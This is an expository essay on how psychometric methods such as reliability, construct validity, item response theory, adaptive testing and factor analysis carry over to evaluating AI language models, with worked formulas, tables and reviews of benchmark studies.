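# Psychometric and management methods for assessing AI systems: what transfers from people to models

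## What psychometric tests measure and what they assume

Psychometrics is the science of measuring human abilities and traits from people's answers to tests. School examinations, intelligence tests, personality questionnaires and many hiring tests draw on it. Nobody can observe attributes such as mathematical reasoning or anxiety directly, so psychometricians infer them from the answers. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, and a quantity inferred from patterns of answers a latent variable.

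People who evaluate AI systems have a similar difficulty. They can see how a language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more of it) answers some questions, and they want to know how it would do on others. Some have turned to psychometrics for methods. Whether those methods work on a model depends on their assumptions about the test-taker, which are easiest to see in a test for children.

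### From marks to mathematics

Pupils in England sit the key stage 2 mathematics test at the end of primary school, aged 10 or 11. Its developers start from the national curriculum, set aside the parts that the test cannot assess, and decide how many marks each area of content and each kind of thinking may carry. The official *2019 Validity framework Key stage 2 Mathematics* (2020) documents these exclusions and mark allocations. The developers then write the items, which are individual questions or tasks. This order is common. TIMSS's *Developing Achievement Instruments* (2024) describes it for an international study of school mathematics and science, which also tries out its new items on pupils in a full-scale field test before making the final selection.

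A pupil's answers, marks and total score can be observed, but whether the pupil has reached the expected standard in mathematics has to be inferred, because that judgement also covers fractions that were not on the paper. The validity framework therefore has to justify five claims: the test represents the curriculum, results are a fair and accurate measure of performance, results are comparable within and across schools, comparisons from year to year allow for differences in difficulty, and the people who use the scores understand them.

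Part of that argument concerns reliability, which is how far a score would repeat if the measurement were repeated. Suppose a pupil could sit many equivalent versions of the test with no memory of the earlier ones. The average over all of them is the pupil's true score, T. On any one day the mark, X, differs from it by an error, E:

X = T + E, and reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X

Nobody can run that experiment, so psychometricians split the test into two halves, measure how well pupils' scores on the halves agree, and average the result over every possible split. This average is Cronbach's alpha. *Parallel universes and parallel measures*, a summary on the British government's website, gives an alpha of 0.883 for the key stage 2 reading test, which means that about 88% of the variation in pupils' scores reflects differences in their true scores and the rest is error. For mathematics,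 FFT Education Datalab's *Test reliability and why it matters for primary school performance tables* (2017) compared pupils' scores on two 40-minute papers worth 35 marks each and found a correlation of 0.88. With that correlation, the typical error in one paper's score is about a third of the standard deviation of pupils' scores.

A test's reliability depends on the group taking it, because the formula includes the spread of true scores in that group. The same 2015 eighth-grade mathematics assessment had a reliability of 0.90 in England and 0.75 in Botswana, according to TIMSS's *Cronbach's Alpha Reliability Coefficient*. A test is also more precise at some ability levels than at others. The 2018 key stage 2 test distinguishes best between pupils near the expected standard, and FFT Education Datalab's *How reliable are Key Stage 2 tests* (2019) shows that its error grows towards both extremes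 of ability.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

A test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the standard treatment of this problem, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

To assess a test's predictive validity, the tester gives the test, later measures some outcome for the same people, and computes the correlation between the scores and the outcome. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. The employer can then use the test without a theory of what it measures.

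Construct validity matters once someone says what a score means. Suppose test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. That number fully describes how well X predicts sweating, but it is weak evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. The investigator then finds that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which makes it fairly safe to drop the ambition hypothesis. The case that X measures proneness to anxiety rests on how well the whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, fits the theory of anxiety.

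A plain correlation is enough for the employer, but Cronbach and Meehl argue that a counsellor often has to predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has a correlation, and can do so only by using a general construct. They add that the outcome first used to check a test may turn out to be a worse measure than the test itself. People accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, but it proved so much more consistent than that sense that nobody now corrects its readings by touch.

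Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the items, the people responding and the context, so whether their meaning carries over to another group is always an empirical question. Messick identifies two threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the construct, or it may also measure something outside it. The second problem can lower or raise scores. Heavy reading demands make a test of subject knowledge too hard for poor readers, and a comprehension passage is too easy for pupils who already know it. Whether a skill falls outside the construct depends on what the score is supposed to reflect. Skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant if the score is supposed to reflect mathematical knowledge, but relevant if it is supposed to reflect a broader "mathematical power".

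### Maximum and typical performance

A mathematics test puts pupils in a situation where they try hard. Work psychologists distinguish this maximum performance, what people can do, from typical performance, what they will do on an ordinary day. Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007) adopts three conditions for maximum performance from earlier work: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the period is short enough for them to sustain their effort. Nearly everyone then tries hard, so ability accounts for more of the remaining differences in performance.

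Klehe and Anderson tested this on 138 students who spent an hour and a half looking up product prices on the websites of two hardware retailers. In the maximum-performance condition, students put in more effort, and their performance correlated less with effort and more with knowledge and skill. An employer who selects on a short test may therefore learn a good deal about applicants' ability but much less about how they would perform day to day.

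Language models have no obvious counterpart to effort, but their scores vary with the wording of the prompt. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of Italian-language tasks, reports a model's best score over a set of prompts separately from its average. The parallel with people is loose because the best score may understate or overstate what the model can do. An untried prompt might produce a better score, and the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

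Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) puts one propensity on a numerical scale. A model at −2 is diffident and may withhold correct answers, while a model at +2 confidently answers questions beyond its knowledge and is often wrong. Two models with the same knowledge could be at opposite ends of this scale and get different test scores.

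### What the methods take for granted

These methods rely on assumptions about the test-takers. The assumptions are roughly true for schoolchildren, partly because testing agencies spend money to make them true.

- The test-takers are many, they are independent of one another, and they come from one population. TIMSS tests nationally representative samples of about 4,000 students from 150 to 200 schools in each grade. Among AI models, many entries in a comparison may be successive versions or fine-tunes (further-trained copies) of one base model, so a hundred of them can amount to far fewer independent cases.
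- Each test-taker is a stable individual. Classical testing assumes that "ability is there first, and that a test samples it", as Rust (2026), in *When Intelligence Left the Test*, puts it. One and the same AI model can give different answers when the prompt changes, when it has tools such as a calculator or web search, or merely because the software picks its words partly at random.
- Preparation is limited. Pupils practise on old papers and have not seen the new one. A model may have met the very items during training, which is contamination, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) warns that it may then reproduce memorised patterns in place of showing what it can do.
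- The test-takers share a human course of development, so the outward signs of an ability are much the same in all of them. A model learns by another route and the signs can come apart: quick thinking often goes with high ability in people, whereas small models run faster than large ones without being more intelligent.
- Everybody sits the test under standard conditions. For the 2023 round TIMSS (2024) sent observers to 812 fourth-grade and 596 eighth-grade sessions to note any departure from the script, the timing or the procedures. With a model, each evaluator chooses the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the degree of randomness.

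When a model takes a test, it is unclear what counts as one test-taker. A model prompted to answer first as a nurse and then as a soldier could be one person tested twice or two people tested once each. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) suggests using the variance to decide. If a model's results differ little across settings, they are treated as repeated measurements of one person, and if they differ a lot, as measurements of a population. The paper proposes the variation within and between humans as a yardstick but otherwise leaves open how much is a lot. The choice matters for the formula above because the same spread counts as error if the model is treated as one person and as true differences if it is treated as a population.

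Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, points out that the choice of which models to include also shapes the scale on which evaluators place them. An education ministry can define its population as all the ten-year-olds in the country, but evaluators have no comparable list of all AI models.

### Benchmarks, and why researchers looked elsewhere

The usual instrument for comparing AI models is the benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level math word problems, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. It resembles a school mathematics test, but benchmarks often lack the work that goes into one, such as defining what the test measures and field-testing its items. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks,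 roughly 22% of which were published without defining what they measure. It also reports that about 8.8% of GSM8K items contain errors, including a scoring rule that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". A field test is meant to catch such items before they affect rankings. When researchers removed the faulty items, DeepSeek-R1 moved from ninth to second among eleven models.

The other complaint is that benchmark results don't generalize well to new tasks, and better items would not fix this. An evaluator can test a chess program by having it play chess, but a general-purpose model will get requests that no evaluator has thought of. Wang and colleagues doubt that the biology and medicine tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, show much about how a model would do as a general medical assistant. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise argue in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation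 with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that benchmark results transfer poorly from one task to another. Evaluators cannot keep up by adding tasks, because even if tasks varied along only six features with ten values each, there would be a million combinations to test.

This is the counsellor's problem again, and Wang and colleagues answer it as Cronbach and Meehl did. Their paper, a version of which the ACM published in May 2026, proposes testing constructs instead of tasks, in three stages. Evaluators first identify the constructs from expert theory or from patterns in the data. For a medical assistant, these might be communication and clinical reasoning. They then write items that depend on the chosen construct and as little as possible on anything else. Finally, they check whether the test's scores are repeatable, correlate with related measures but not with unrelated ones, and predict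 an outcome such as user satisfaction. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, shares several authors with this paper and develops the idea for medical AI.

Wang and colleagues propose the right checks, but they promise results before those checks have been done. They write that evaluators could "confidently predict" a medical assistant's performance from its scores on the essential constructs, without testing it on specific tasks. Their evidence that constructs predict performance comes from studies of people, such as those that forecast school grades from cognitive ability and self-esteem. But they also warn that the link between a construct and its signs in humans may not hold in an AI system, and they cite models whose answers to a personality questionnaire changed substantially when the order of the questions was reversed. Their confidence about the medical assistant therefore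 assumes a good result at the third stage.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, reaches a similar position by drawing on the cognitive sciences, which have long assessed intelligence in different species. He distinguishes performance, the expected result of a system on a given instance of a task, from capability, the underlying property that explains why results differ. For example, a system that solves every maze up to ten squares wide and none that is wider scores 80% on a test where 80% of the mazes are that small, and 50% on a test where half are. The system is the same in both cases, and "mazes up to ten squares wide" describes it better than either percentage. A properly measured capability should not change with the mix of easy and hard items. Percentages also don't separate systems at the top of the scale, where two systems can both score 99% and differ a good deal in what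 they can do.

This approach requires evaluators to know what each item demands, which Burden grants makes the work harder. He is also wary of using tests designed for a different kind of subject. A dog would score zero on a human intelligence test, partly because it cannot read, and we would learn little about the dog from the score. He wants evaluators to adopt the cognitive sciences' practice of inferring a capability from varied tasks that suit the subject, with prediction as the aim. In his view, evaluations matter because people will deploy systems based on the results.

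### Three questions about transfer

Whether psychometrics transfers to AI is not one question, and an answer to any of the following leaves the others open.

Item response theory is a family of models that estimate a test-taker's ability together with the difficulty of each item. It was developed around human examinees, and Stanford AIMS Lab reports that it also fits data from AI benchmarks well. That is encouraging about the statistics, but the equations would fit just as well if the latent variable were familiarity with the test format rather than ability.

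A test score that reflects the construct "mathematical reasoning" in pupils may reflect something else in a model. Testing whether the construct applies to models requires new evidence from models, of the kind that Cronbach and Meehl collected for anxiety.

Whether the scores predict what matters is a separate question. They might do so even when the construct is poorly defined, as the employer's block test does. But a benchmark could fit the equations, measure something any teacher would recognise as mathematics, and still not predict how often the model will get a client's tax return wrong.

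## Estimating ability from test answers

A percentage score depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions, so Burden's maze-solver could score 80% on one test and 50% on another without changing. Item response theory (IRT) jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of who answered which questions correctly. With both estimates, an evaluator can compare models that answered different questions.

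### The two-parameter model

A common version of IRT gives each test-taker one number and each item two:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability of a correct answer, and θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability, and a test-taker whose ability equals it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises with ability around this point. The logistic function, σ, has an S-shaped curve and converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

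On an item with a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 1, a model at θ = 0 has a(θ − b) = −1.5 and passes 18% of the time. A model at θ = 1 passes 50% of the time, and one at θ = 2 passes 82%. If a were 0.5 instead, the models at 0 and 2 would pass 38% and 62% of the time, so a correct answer would be much weaker evidence of high ability.

Evaluators first calibrate the items by collecting answers from many models and finding the abilities (θ), difficulties (b) and discriminations (a) that make all the answers most probable. They don't need to know the difficulties in advance, because if only models that do well on other items pass an item, it is probably hard. To score a new model, they keep a and b fixed and find the θ that makes its answers most probable. They can then also predict how the model will do on questions it has not yet answered (Stanford AIMS Lab, *Learning*).

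These ability estimates assume that one number describes a test-taker well enough, and that once we know that number, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Evaluators often set the average of the calibrating models to 0 and their standard deviation to 1, so θ = 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above those models' average.

When all models answer the same items, each model's θ estimate under two-parameter IRT depends only on the summed discriminations of the items it got right. If all the items discriminate equally, a model that passes only the ten hardest of twenty items gets the same θ as one that passes only the ten easiest. Item difficulty affects the comparison between models only when they answer different items.

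### Choosing the next question

Some questions are a waste of time for some test-takers. If a model is almost certain to fail an item, its failure tells the evaluator next to nothing. Psychometricians measure how much an answer narrows the estimate of θ by its Fisher information:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

For the item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, the information is 0.56 for a model at θ = 1, 0.34 for one at θ = 0 and only 0.02 for one at θ = −2. The total information is the sum over items, and the standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of that total. Sixteen items that each provide 0.56 give a total of about 9 and a standard error of about a third of a unit.

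An adaptive test uses this formula after every answer. The program estimates θ from the answers so far, gives the unused item with the most information at that estimate, and then estimates θ again. It stops after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough. Suppose the current estimate is 0 and three items remain. The first, with b = 0 and a = 1, has information 0.25. The second, with b = 4 and a = 1.5, is so hard that its information is below 0.01. The program picks the third, our item with b = 1 and a = 1.5, because its higher discrimination outweighs its being slightly too hard. The GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, is adaptive, which is why strong candidates often feel that the questions keep getting harder.

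### Shorter tests for AI models

AI researchers first adopted these methods largely to save money. Running one model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, can take more than 4,000 hours of processor time or cost over $10,000. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) asked how few questions would give nearly the same score. They took the results of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. They calibrated the IRT model on three quarters of these models and kept the rest for testing. They then grouped items with similar estimated properties, kept one item from each group and weighted it by the group's size. A new model answers only those items, and the IRT model helps to estimate its results on the rest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, the method used 100 of about 14,000 items to estimate the full score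 with an average error of about 2%. It also worked when the models kept for testing were the most recent ones.

*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) used data from more than 5,000 models to cut six benchmarks, with 28,632 items in total, to under 3% of their original size. The typical error in estimating a model's full score from the remaining items was 1.24% for a single benchmark and 0.58% for the total.

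These savings are large, but both methods estimate the benchmark's own score, so any flaws in that score carry over to the estimates. With an error of 2%, they also can't reliably rank two models that are one point apart. Neither method is adaptive, since both give every model the same short test.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) restored it in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models, then tracked six other models through pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text, using 61 to 94 saved copies of each. To keep the test from being too easy, they excluded models related to the six test models from the calibration.

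The paper measures the error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its result on another benchmark for the same capability, such as predicting MMLU rank from ARC Challenge. It also measures how much the results varied from one saved copy of the model to the next. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

| Measure and number of items | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
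|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank, 10 items | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in predicted rank, 100 items | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Error in predicted rank, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation, 10 items | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation, 100 items | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Fluctuation, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in prediction comes from replacing the percentage with an ability estimate. At 100 items and above, nearly all of the drop in fluctuation comes from choosing the items adaptively. Madaan and colleagues had earlier written of a "false promise" of IRT because short IRT-based tests gave noisier results. Hofmann and colleagues also found that results from the 100 items selected by tinyBenchmarks fluctuated more (30.5) than results from 100 random items (19.8). They attributed the noise to giving every model the same items.

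The adaptive test also mostly avoided mislabelled questions, although nobody had told the program which ones they were. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. Strong models do little better than weak ones on a mislabelled item, so its discrimination is low. The formula for choosing items squares discrimination, so the program rarely selects these items.

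I would not read too much into the word "validity", which Hofmann and colleagues use for the prediction of ranks.

Agreement between two multiple-choice benchmarks falls far short of the pattern of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for, since both could reward the same skill at answering multiple-choice questions. The test models were also unfinished and had between 2.8 and 65 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to a finished commercial system.

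Later work has widened the method. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that adaptive testing needs only 30 to 89 items per benchmark. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends it from right-or-wrong answers to graded scores, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to safety benchmarks.

### The case for adaptive testing

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, argue that AI evaluation should move from fixed benchmarks to adaptive tests, partly to reduce costs. A model may change its answer because of a spelling mistake in the question, but its ability does not change during a short test in which it learns nothing, so they want evaluators to treat the fluctuation as measurement error and report its size. They also want evaluators to stop weighting all items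 equally. In the reading benchmark SQuAD, stronger models were less likely to be marked correct on the item with the most negative discrimination, which had an annotation error. If a medical system scores 20% on one benchmark and 99% on another, evaluators can use shared items or shared test-takers to put both results on one scale.

Zhuang and colleagues argue that a method designed for people should also work on models because AI systems, like people, behave in uniform ways. People share a biology, and language models share an architecture, a training task and probably much of their training data. The researchers cite work that predicted a new model's performance from records of earlier models with an R² above 0.95, meaning the predictions accounted for more than 95% of the variation. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether psychometric principles fully apply to AI or whether the field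 needs its own "machine psychometrics".

One of their proposals is to flag a model that passes hard items and fails easy ones, because it may have seen the hard ones in training. But Maia Polo and colleagues warn that a model with a new architecture or new training data might have such a profile without having seen the items, and that their own estimates would then be less accurate. An evaluator cannot tell from the answers alone whether the model has seen the items or is unlike the models used for calibration.

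### Thousands of questions, few models

A developer of human tests may have hundreds of items and thousands of people to try them on. In AI there are usually more items than models. Maia Polo and colleagues had 395 models and about 14,000 items for MMLU, and 30 models and about 10,000 items for HELM.

Suppose half of 30 models pass an item. If those models were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate would run from about 32% to 68%, compared with 47% to 53% for 1,000 test-takers. Now suppose the 30 models belong to ten families whose members nearly always give the same answers. The evidence is then closer to that of ten models, and the interval widens to between 19% and 81%, so an item that looks moderately hard could well be easy.

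Discrimination is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how the pass rate changes with ability, and there may be only a handful of models at each level. If no model passes an item, the data put no upper limit on its difficulty. Researchers deal with this by adding priors, assumptions about what values are plausible before seeing the data, but the fewer the models, the more the estimates reflect the priors. Hofmann and colleagues note that all the items that every calibrating model failed get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all of them quickly reaches those items, and the test can no longer measure how much better it is. This is a serious limitation for frontier models, which people most want to measure.

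Adaptive testing can make the reported standard error too small. It selects items with high estimated discrimination from a pool of thousands, and some of the highest estimates will be high by luck. The standard error formula does not account for this because it treats a and b as known.

Noisy item estimates can still give a good estimate of the total, because many of the errors cancel out. Maia Polo and colleagues got average errors of about 2% even on HELM, using 100 items for each of its ten parts. So a small calibration may be good enough for predicting a benchmark score but a poor basis for judging whether one question is harder than another. Maia Polo's and Hofmann's teams both recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models.

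### One scale for whole benchmarks

Individual answers are often unavailable, and a benchmark that separates today's models may be far too hard for those of three years ago. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around both problems by treating each whole benchmark as one item:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to a test question's discrimination. The formula predicts a percentage score on a benchmark instead of the probability of one correct answer. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is one unit higher should score 73%.

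The paper fits this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover fewer than one in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

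The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that this is false and that they assumed it for simplicity. It fails in some of their own results, where Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The predictions were still decent overall, with an average R² of 0.81 across benchmarks with more than 40 scores. However, they were checked against the same data used for the fit, which is easier than predicting new results.

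Using whole benchmarks also has a drawback. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice without adding any questions. The newest benchmarks also have few high scores so far, and Ho and colleagues think the difficulty of these benchmarks is probably overestimated.

### Are the steps equal?

GPT-5 scores 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. If so, a later model that reached 170 would be as large an advance over GPT-5 as GPT-5 was over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI adds that other things we care about may not rise at the same rate as the index.

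The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* denies that the scale can support such comparisons. Degrees Celsius are equal steps, so we can say that one day warmed up twice as much as another. IQ points are equal steps only because test developers fit people's ranks to a bell curve, and nobody has shown that going from 85 to 100 is the same gain in intelligence as going from 130 to 145. In the ECI, the logistic curve determines the size of the steps. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it puts scores of 27% and 50% one unit apart and scores of 50% and 88% two units apart. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well, and they would space the models differently.

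Changing the scale can reverse which of two gaps between models is larger. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60, o1-high at 2.28 and GPT-5-high at 2.65 on their original scale, so the gap between GPT-4 and o1-high is nearly twice the gap between o1-high and GPT-5-high. They also give a formula for converting these values into METR's time horizon, which measures models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. The formula gives roughly 4, 46 and 181 minutes, which keeps the models in the same order but makes the second gap about three times the first.

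The more serious worry in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* is that developers design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived shortly afterwards. But the essay points out that many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about the same time, with slopes around 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The index may therefore have come to favour what the new models were good at. This evidence is far from conclusive, as the essay acknowledges, but the index alone cannot rule the explanation out.

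The index can still be used to rank models roughly. Stretching the scale unevenly does not change which model is ahead, and according to the essay, a higher score is still usually a sign of a better model. Rankings are less reliable when scores are close, and the ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data lay within about 0.2 units of one another. A specialised model can also rank low overall while excelling in its own field.

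Predicted scores also stay exactly the same if we stretch the scale and redraw every benchmark's curve to match. The index can predict a measure outside its own data, too. In Ho and colleagues' test, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) judges methods mainly by how well they predict a model's performance on over 100 benchmarks. Its method of choosing items by both cost and information cut the cost of evaluation by more than 80% without making the predictions worse.

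Forecasts of future models are less certain. Ho and colleagues extend a straight line to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, but whether the trend is straight depends on the scale used, and the data don't show which scale will keep it straight. A forecaster can at least convert the line into expected scores on named benchmarks and compare them with later results. When Ho and colleagues tested the method on past data, a line fitted to the data available in September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's results.

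## How strongly skills go together in people and in AI models

Epoch AI's index summarizes each model's capability in a single number. That number is informative only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people for more than a century, and AI researchers now use their methods to look for it in models.

### The positive manifold in people

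In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' results in Classics, French, English, mathematics and other subjects. Pupils who did well in one tended to do well in the rest. Later psychologists found the same with tests of vocabulary, memory, spatial reasoning and speed. They call the fact that scores on different ability tests all correlate positively the positive manifold. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 datasets and arranged abilities in three layers, with many narrow skills at the bottom, a few broad abilities such as reasoning and memory above them, and one general ability at the top.

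The correlations are far from perfect. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. School subjects correlate more strongly. In PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, the correlation between mathematics and science has usually been between 0.8 and 0.9.

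The PISA figures are estimates for the underlying abilities, after a correction for measurement error. Error makes two sets of scores agree less than the abilities behind them do:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If mathematics and science ability correlate at 0.85 and each test has a reliability of 0.8, the test scores correlate at only 0.68. In German data from PISA 2000, correlations corrected for measurement error were 0.12 to 0.24 higher than the uncorrected ones. Most studies of AI models report uncorrected correlations, so it is fairer to compare them with the uncorrected correlations for people.

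PISA's science test also covers biology and the earth sciences, so it is a rough measure of physics ability. Students who go on to advanced physics vary less in ability than a whole year group, so correlations between their scores are usually lower.

### What factor analysis does with the correlations

Ten tests have 45 correlations between them, too many to take in at a glance. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few latent variables that would account for these correlations. Principal component analysis is a close relative of factor analysis and the easiest to calculate by hand.

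Rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1. K tests then have a total variance of K. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much of that total as possible. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, r, the best weights are equal, and the component's share of the total is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K

Ten tests that all correlate at 0.3 give a share of 37%, and ten that correlate at 0.8 give 82%. But the share also depends on how many tests there are:

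| Correlation between tests | 2 tests | 10 tests | 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 37% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% | 81% |

The first component of two tests accounts for half the variance even if the tests are uncorrelated. A report that one component "explains 50% of performance" therefore means little unless we know the number of tests. In real data, the correlations differ from pair to pair, and putting their average into the formula gives the smallest share that the first component can have.

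Factor analysis, unlike principal component analysis, counts only the variance that tests share and excludes what is specific to each test. When every pair of tests correlates at r, a single factor accounts for a share r of the total variance. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 therefore give a factor share of 50%, while the first principal component's share is 55%. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the factor fully explains why two tests correlate, their correlation equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

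Psychologists call the largest factor in people's test scores the general factor. It typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, according to Ilić and Gignac's review. Researchers have also found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer. The factor summarizes the correlations between tests, but researchers cannot tell from it what produced them. One underlying ability could produce the correlations, but so could many small abilities if each test draws on a large and overlapping set of them.

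### One factor or three

Studies of AI models have all found mostly positive correlations, but they disagree about how many factors are needed.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM. The models came out between 2020 and early 2023, and many were versions of GPT-3. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using a procedure that weighs fit to the data against simplicity, they settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. They concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

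Their three factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Analysts who keep several factors usually rotate them, redistributing the shared variance so that each test loads mainly on one factor. Rotation doesn't change the total, but it spreads any general factor across the rotated factors, so the 33% doesn't measure the general factor's strength. With 27 tasks and an average correlation of 0.56, the first principal component of the same scores must account for at least 58% of the variance. Even after rotation, the comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51.

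Twenty-nine models is also a very small sample for this kind of analysis, and the three factors fitted the data poorly. They scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually look for 0.95. But a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks.

The names of the factors are less certain than the groups. Two mathematics benchmarks load heavily on "reasoning" (0.96 and 0.86), but a test of social bias and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, load even more heavily. Burnell and colleagues suggest that both tests require a model to reason its way past a tempting wrong answer. Another explanation is that developers trained some models to be unbiased, truthful and good at following instructions together. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained on examples of instructions and good responses,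 did score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on language modelling.

Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. They began with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose 12 tests, nine of them from MMLU, to represent four broad abilities identified in people: reasoning about new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading, and specialised knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and their average was 0.73.

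The test results did not separate into the four abilities. A statistical model that assumed those abilities produced negative variances, which are impossible, and models with only one or two factors fitted poorly. The model that fitted had a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. Ilić and Gignac arrived at this model after looking at the data, so it needs to be confirmed on new AI models.

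The most recent of these analyses, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), covers 156 models and ten newer benchmarks, including AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects). The researchers kept only the factors that explained more variance than the corresponding factors in random data of the same size. One factor remained. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

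Epoch AI compared model rankings on 15 benchmarks pair by pair, without using factor analysis. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Model rankings were therefore nearly as similar across categories as within them.

The next table compares these results. The last column applies the formula to ten tests, using each study's average correlation, to remove the effect of the number of tests.

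| Test-takers | Tests | Average correlation | First component if there were ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, as reviewed by Ilić and Gignac | varies | 0.45–0.50 | 50–55% |
| 29 models, Burnell and colleagues | 27 | 0.56 | 60% |
| 591 models, Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 0.73 | 76% |
| 156 models, Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | 0.75 (implied by the loadings) | 77% |
| Models with scores in common, Epoch AI | 15 | 0.73 (median, ranks) | 76% |

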